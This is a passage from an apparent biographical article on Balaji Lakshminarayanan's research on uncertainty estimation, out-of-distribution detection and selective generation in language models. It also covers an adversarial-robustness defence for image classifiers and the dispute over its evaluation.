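Developers using the method also need some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using a separate set of OOD examples, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They found that simulated examples can be used instead, but a developer who simulates the wrong kind of unfamiliar input could still choose a poor amount.

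### Why separate starts give different networks

In the benchmark, ensembles usually handled changed data better than approximate Bayesian methods. In December 2019, a paper led by Stanislav Fort proposed an explanation based on the loss landscape, the surface formed by treating each possible setting of a network's weights as a location and its training loss as the height there. Training moves downhill to one of many low places. Most practical Bayesian approximations describe the area around a single low place, whereas networks that start from different random weights may end up in different ones.

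In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether this leads to different predictions. They trained networks from separate starting points, then made variants of single trained networks by moving the weights in random directions, applying dropout, and sampling from two kinds of bell curve fitted to the last steps of training. They counted how often two networks chose different labels and adjusted for accuracy, because inaccurate networks disagree more simply by making more mistakes.

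Separately trained networks disagreed with each other more than equally accurate variants of one network did. This held for three network designs on CIFAR-10 and in larger tests on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

The difference was also large on unfamiliar images. The team showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the predicted probabilities were within each group of five, with zero meaning identical predictions. Separate starts gave 0.384, random directions around one solution gave 0.155, and the two bell curves gave 0.087 and 0.034. Averaging five predictions does little to reduce overconfidence when they are nearly identical.

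Distance between weights was a poor guide to difference in predictions, since some variants were far from the original network in weight space but predicted almost the same labels. A straight line between two solutions crosses a barrier of high loss, but Fort and colleagues also traced a curved path between them on which the loss stayed low. Accuracy barely changed along this path but the predictions did, so the solutions are distinct because of what they predict. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* accepts Fort's explanation and describes the solutions as separated by barriers of high loss, which is true of the straight line but not the curved path.

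The study explains why the networks in an ensemble disagree. It didn't compare ensembles with a single larger network, so it doesn't answer the later objection from Abe and colleagues that this disagreement adds little warning that the data has changed.

### SNGP: distance awareness in one network

An ordinary classifier bases its confidence mainly on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so it can be confident without good reason about an input that is far from both the boundary and all the training data. In a simple two-dimensional test, an ensemble had the same fault because all its members were confident in the same regions with no training data.

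Mondrian forests had avoided this by becoming less certain away from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a method meant to give a single neural network the same property. Jeremiah Liu led the work.

The paper first considers a classifier that has no information about unfamiliar inputs and needs to limit its worst possible score. It should weight its prediction by the probability that the input is familiar, and spread the remaining weight evenly across the classes. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives "cat" 90%, but there is only a 30% chance that the input is familiar. It should then report 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for "cat". This rule is cautious because it assumes the worst case for unfamiliar inputs.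 A classifier that has learned "truck" could reasonably do better than even probabilities when it sees a pickup. But any such rule needs an estimate of how familiar the input is, which is the argument for distance awareness.

SNGP makes two changes to a network. A neural network turns an input into a list of features, and its output layer turns the features into class scores. SNGP replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with distance from the features of the training examples. In the journal version, the network divides each class score by

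√(1 + λv),

where v is the variance and λ is usually π/8. A variance of 7.6 gives a divisor of 2, which would cut the 98% confidence in the earlier example to 88%. In effect, SNGP gives every input its own temperature, so it can make the larger correction for strange inputs that ordinary temperature scaling misses. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random features and computes the variance from one pass through the data at the end of training.

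This only works if unfamiliar inputs get different features from familiar ones. Training rewards a network for separating the classes, so the network may discard all other information and give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. The second change, spectral normalisation, is meant to prevent this. It applies to networks built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If two inputs are a distance d apart and their corrections differ by at most αd, the outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. With α = 0.1, the distance after ten blocks is between 0.35d and 2.59d, so different inputs cannot get the same features.

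Spectral normalisation limits the corrections by estimating the most that each weight matrix can stretch its input and shrinking the matrix if that exceeds a set bound. A tight bound also restricts what the network can learn, so developers tune it, and the journal version recommends preserving distances only approximately.

The 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 show what this saves. Accuracy and ECE are for corrupted images.

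| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 3.91 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 38.10 ms |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 6.25 ms |

SNGP was nearly as well calibrated as the ensemble and six times faster, but it achieved only about a third of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. It was also about 60% slower than an ordinary network. In a language test, the model had to recognise requests outside a chatbot's 150 services. SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.897 for an ordinary network, and took about a fifth of the ensemble's time.

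Liu, Padhy and colleagues extended the tests in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which dblp lists as published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. On ImageNet, SNGP had a slightly lower ECE than an ensemble of ordinary networks (0.013 against 0.017) but also lower accuracy (76.1% against 77.9%). On the bacteria benchmark, it matched the ensemble with an AUROC of 0.672, well below the 0.755 that Ren's likelihood ratio had reached in 2019.

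Results in the longer paper also raise doubts about spectral normalisation. In 2020, the Gaussian-process layer alone had an ECE of 0.175 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and adding spectral normalisation cut it to 0.090. In the new tests, adding it only cut the ECE from 0.100 to 0.099, so almost all the improvement on these images came from the Gaussian-process layer. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the baselines had changed too. Spectral normalisation still clearly helped in the chatbot test, where it raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969.

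Liu and colleagues recommend combining SNGP with ensembles when computing power allows. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks had an ECE of 0.042 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, less than half that of an ordinary ensemble. On clean ImageNet images, however, its ECE was 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP network. One possible reason is that averaging lowers confidence, which can make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks too cautious. Lakshminarayanan had reported a similar effect in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, a paper with Yeming Wen, Tran, Snoek and others. According to its abstract, ensembles and some kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) each reduce confidence, and together they reduce it too much. The team proposed a correction that kept the gains in accuracy.

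Liu and Lakshminarayanan also worked with Kehang Han on drug discovery. They found that a network predicting whether drugs harm the heart often made its overconfident mistakes on molecules far from its training data. Adding SNGP reduced those mistakes without lowering accuracy.

### Pretrained models and Plex

By 2021, developers increasingly started from large models already trained on broad data. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that such models raised the best AUROC from 85% to 96% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and from 66% to 77% on the bacteria benchmark. With one example image from each unfamiliar class, the image AUROC rose to 98.7%.

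Such examples are available for some medical problems. Lakshminarayanan worked with a large team on a classifier for skin conditions, many of which are too rare for a model to learn individually. The team used some of the rare conditions to train several "abstain" classes, then tested the model on other rare conditions left out of its training data. According to the abstract, this approach detected the new conditions better than existing methods that learn from outliers.

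*Plex* (2022), led by Tran with Liu, Snoek, Ren, Lakshminarayanan and 21 others, brought these lines of work together. Earlier papers had usually tested one ability at a time. *Plex* defines a reliable model as one that does well at three kinds of task:

- **Uncertainty:** for example, answering only when confident, or noticing that an input belongs to no known class.
- **Robust generalisation:** staying accurate, and giving good probabilities, on both familiar and changed data.
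- **Adaptation:** learning from a few examples, or choosing which examples would be most useful to label next.

The workshop abstract on Google Research's page covers 11 types of task across 36 datasets. The team extended pretrained models for images and text to create ViT-Plex and T5-Plex. The abstract reports large improvements over the previous best results across the tasks, with pretraining sets of up to 4 billion examples. Developers had previously designed and tuned a separate model for each kind of reliability, but a single Plex model could be the starting point for all of them. The team also tried Plex on harder combinations, such as recognising, without task-specific training, that an image belongs to none of the known classes.

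## Google DeepMind since 2023: language models, Gemini and his present role

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. This put Lakshminarayanan back in the same organisation as the DeepMind colleagues he had left around 2020. He was already working on language models by then. Two of his papers with Jie Ren deal with selective generation, in which a language model withholds an output when a score suggests that it is poor. The first, from before the merger, gives his affiliation as Google Research, and the second, from after it, gives Google DeepMind.

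### Unfamiliar articles and poor summaries

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied models that turn one text into another, such as summarisers and translators. These models write one token at a time, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. When the team gave CNN articles to a summariser trained on BBC news articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

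Perplexity, the obvious warning sign, worked badly. It measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, averaged over the tokens. Articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* tended to get lower perplexity than the familiar BBC ones, a failure like the one Nalisnick's team found in image models in 2018.

The team turned to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent a text internally. They averaged these over each text to get a single point, then fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the points for 10,000 training articles. The distance of a new point z from the cloud is

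MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the centre of the cloud and Σ describes its spread. This is a squared distance measured in units of the spread. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, moving 2 units from the centre adds 1 to the distance along the first axis and 16 along the second.

A text may be far from the BBC articles only because it is unusual in general. The team therefore fitted a second distribution to a broad collection of web pages and subtracted a text's distance to it from the distance to the BBC articles. Ren's 2019 work on likelihood ratios used a background model for the same purpose. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. The team also scored the summaries this way and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The table gives the AUROC for scores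 based on the summaries.

| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Distance, background subtracted | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

A model can handle some unfamiliar texts well, so detecting them is only part of the problem. In the translation tests, every method failed to flag legal texts as unfamiliar, with AUROCs of about 0.5 or lower. But the English–French model translated legal texts better than any other unfamiliar material, so withholding those translations would have been a mistake.

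To measure quality directly, the team asked online workers to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, a quarter of them from BBC articles and the rest from three unfamiliar sources. The team then compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Perplexity had a τ of 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues. The distance score was nearly useless among BBC articles, at 0.053, but reached 0.385 when all four sources were pooled, against 0.300 for perplexity.

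Combining perplexity and distance worked better than using either alone. The team ranked every output on both scores and added the percentiles, so an output at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for distance gets 110. The system withholds the outputs with the highest totals. This raised τ to 0.415. Ignoring ties, the combined score puts about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 65% for perplexity alone. The improvement is useful, but a system using this score would still let through many poor summaries.

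The paper also compared these scores with an ensemble, which did worse. Ren and colleagues considered ensembles too costly for this purpose anyway.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

The distance method is hard to apply to a large general-purpose language model. The training data are too vast and varied to summarise with one cloud of embeddings, and extracting embeddings from a finished system takes a lot of engineering. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that needs only the model's answers and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens.

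Earlier research had found that the probability of a whole answer says little about its quality. One reason is that the probability shrinks with every extra token, which penalises long answers. But the same models can be quite well calibrated when they choose a letter in a multiple-choice test or judge a statement true or false. The team therefore turned open questions into questions of those kinds. Their full method has four steps:

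1. Sample four answers to the question from the model and remove duplicates.
2. Label the answers A, B, C and so on, add "None of the above", and ask the model to choose. Keep the proposed answer with the highest probability.
3. Show the model that answer by itself, ask whether it is a good one, and record the probability of "Yes".
4. Subtract the probability that the model gave to "None of the above" in the second step.

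If the model gives "Yes" 70% and had given "None of the above" 40%, the confidence score is 0.3. The system can reply "Sorry, I don't know" when the score is too low.

The multiple-choice step is good for picking an answer but gives a misleading measure of confidence. If two of the sampled answers are right, they split the probability, so each looks doubtful. If all the sampled answers are wrong, the model still has to choose one. The yes-or-no question avoids the first problem because the model judges each answer separately, and "None of the above" reduces the second.

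The main test used Google's PaLM 2 model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A separate model graded the answers. The ranking column shows how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Score | Accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 48.2% | 39.8% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 52.8% | 50.1% |
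| Multiple choice | 58.3% | 53.2% |
| Multiple choice with "None of the above" | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| Yes-or-no question | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Full method | 58.1% | 75.3% |

The paper's ranking metric, "calibration-AUC", does not measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.2 and every wrong one 0.1 would score 100%, even though its confidence in the right answers would be far too low. A good ranking is enough to decide which answers to withhold, but users can't learn from it how likely an answer is to be right.

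Adding "None of the above" improved the multiple-choice ranking by 19 points but barely changed accuracy. The full method, however, hardly beat the plain yes-or-no question, which resembles a method that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022. The full method ranked answers slightly better but was slightly less accurate, and the two were almost level on a third measure that combines accuracy with the benefit of withholding answers.

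The large improvement also comes from one model on one set of questions, and the results were much weaker elsewhere. With OpenAI's GPT-3, the best ranking score was 51.7%, little better than chance, although OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities needed to test the "None of the above" option. On 1,000 summaries of Reddit posts, the full method scored 52.1%, below length-adjusted probability at 53.2% and another form of self-evaluation, which did best at 55.2%. The model that marked these summaries agreed with human ratings only 71% of the time, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

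Self-evaluation can also fail when a model has learned a misconception, because the model may give it as an answer and then approve it. Disagreement between separately trained models, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied in 2026, might expose some of these errors. But they did not test self-evaluation, and an ensemble would require the extra computation that Ren's team wanted to avoid.

### *Ensemble everything everywhere*

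Lakshminarayanan's next paper returned to images and dealt with adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. They are harder to handle than the corruptions in the 2019 benchmark, such as blur, which were not aimed at any particular model. The usual defence against them is adversarial training, which had been an optional part of the deep ensembles recipe.

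Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to get the same protection from the design of the classifier. They presented the work as a step towards aligning machine vision with human vision, since these alterations fool machines but rarely people. The design has three parts:

- **Several resolutions:** The classifier sees four copies of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts. The inspiration was the constant small movements of the human eye.
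- **Predictions from inner layers:** When an altered photograph of a dog makes a network answer "car", its earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog. The design therefore takes predictions from many layers of one network and treats them as an ensemble.
- **A cautious way to combine them:** An average lets one badly fooled member decide the result. If four members give "car" a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 100, the average is 20.8 but the median is still 1. The authors' method, CrossMax, first adjusts the scores so that no member or class dominates, then takes the median or a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average.

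The standard test lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The paper reported that, without adversarial training, the classifier still correctly labelled about 72% of altered images from CIFAR-10 and 48% from CIFAR-100. Some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best previous results by 5 and 9 percentage points.

Three months later, researchers including Nicholas Carlini, then also at Google DeepMind, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich disputed this. The corrected version of their report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), argues that the randomness and the way of combining predictions had prevented the standard test from finding harmful alterations that existed. To check the test, they modified the classifier so that every image had a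 harmful alteration within the limit, and the original test found one for only 60% of them.

They then trained the classifier with the code Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, and ran stronger tests on 100 images from each dataset. The table gives the share of images the classifier labeled correctly.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
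| Stronger tests | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The 72% in the original paper came from a larger model that was trained for longer and had not been released, so the fair comparison for CIFAR-10 is the fall from 62% to 11%.

The first version of the re-evaluation had put the classifier's accuracy even lower, near zero. Fort found that an error in its code had allowed alterations up to 20 times larger than the limit, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier. Fort, by then an independent researcher, wrote this reply alone.

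Fort also questioned whether every wrong label should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two altered images that had fooled the classifier and asked the audience to choose from a few labels. Most people chose the same labels as the classifier, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If an alteration also changes what people see, the classifier has arguably not made a mistake. But he showed only two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the successful alterations looked meaningful to people.

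The episode also weakens the paper's underlying idea that a classifier should be robust if the alterations that fool it look meaningful to people. The alterations that fooled this classifier often did look meaningful, but it still failed most of the time. Even Fort's figure, for a stronger model, is less than half of the 48% in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues did see value in using several resolutions for other purposes, such as generating images and showing what a classifier has learned.

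### Gemini and his present title

The clearest record of his work on Google's products is *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models. A revised version lists Lakshminarayanan and Jeremiah Liu, his co-author on SNGP, as co-leads of "Gemini App AutoEval". The name probably refers to automatic evaluation, in which software scores the chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Dustin Tran, who led *Plex*, is listed as a co-lead for evaluation of the app. All three had worked on reliability at Google Brain.

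The later report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes him in a single list of well over a thousand contributors without giving their roles, so it doesn't show what he did. Liu, Jasper Snoek and Stanislav Fort are on the same list.

He has published far less since 2023. dblp lists eleven different papers dated 2023 but only one from 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which was still the newest entry in May 2025. Work on Gemini may explain the drop. One of the 2023 papers describes a detector for unfamiliar images that lets users specify in words what counts as familiar. According to the abstract on Google Research's page, the detector needs no extra training and beat earlier methods on every benchmark tested. Another 2023 paper introduces introspective self-play, which trains a network to predict which examples are affected by bias in the dataset. This improves the network's uncertainty estimates,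 which developers can use to find more examples from under-represented groups.

Google Research's page still describes him as a research scientist at Google Brain. A June 2026 copy of his X biography lists him as a Principal Research Scientist at DeepMind, a more senior grade than the staff research scientist post he held in 2021.
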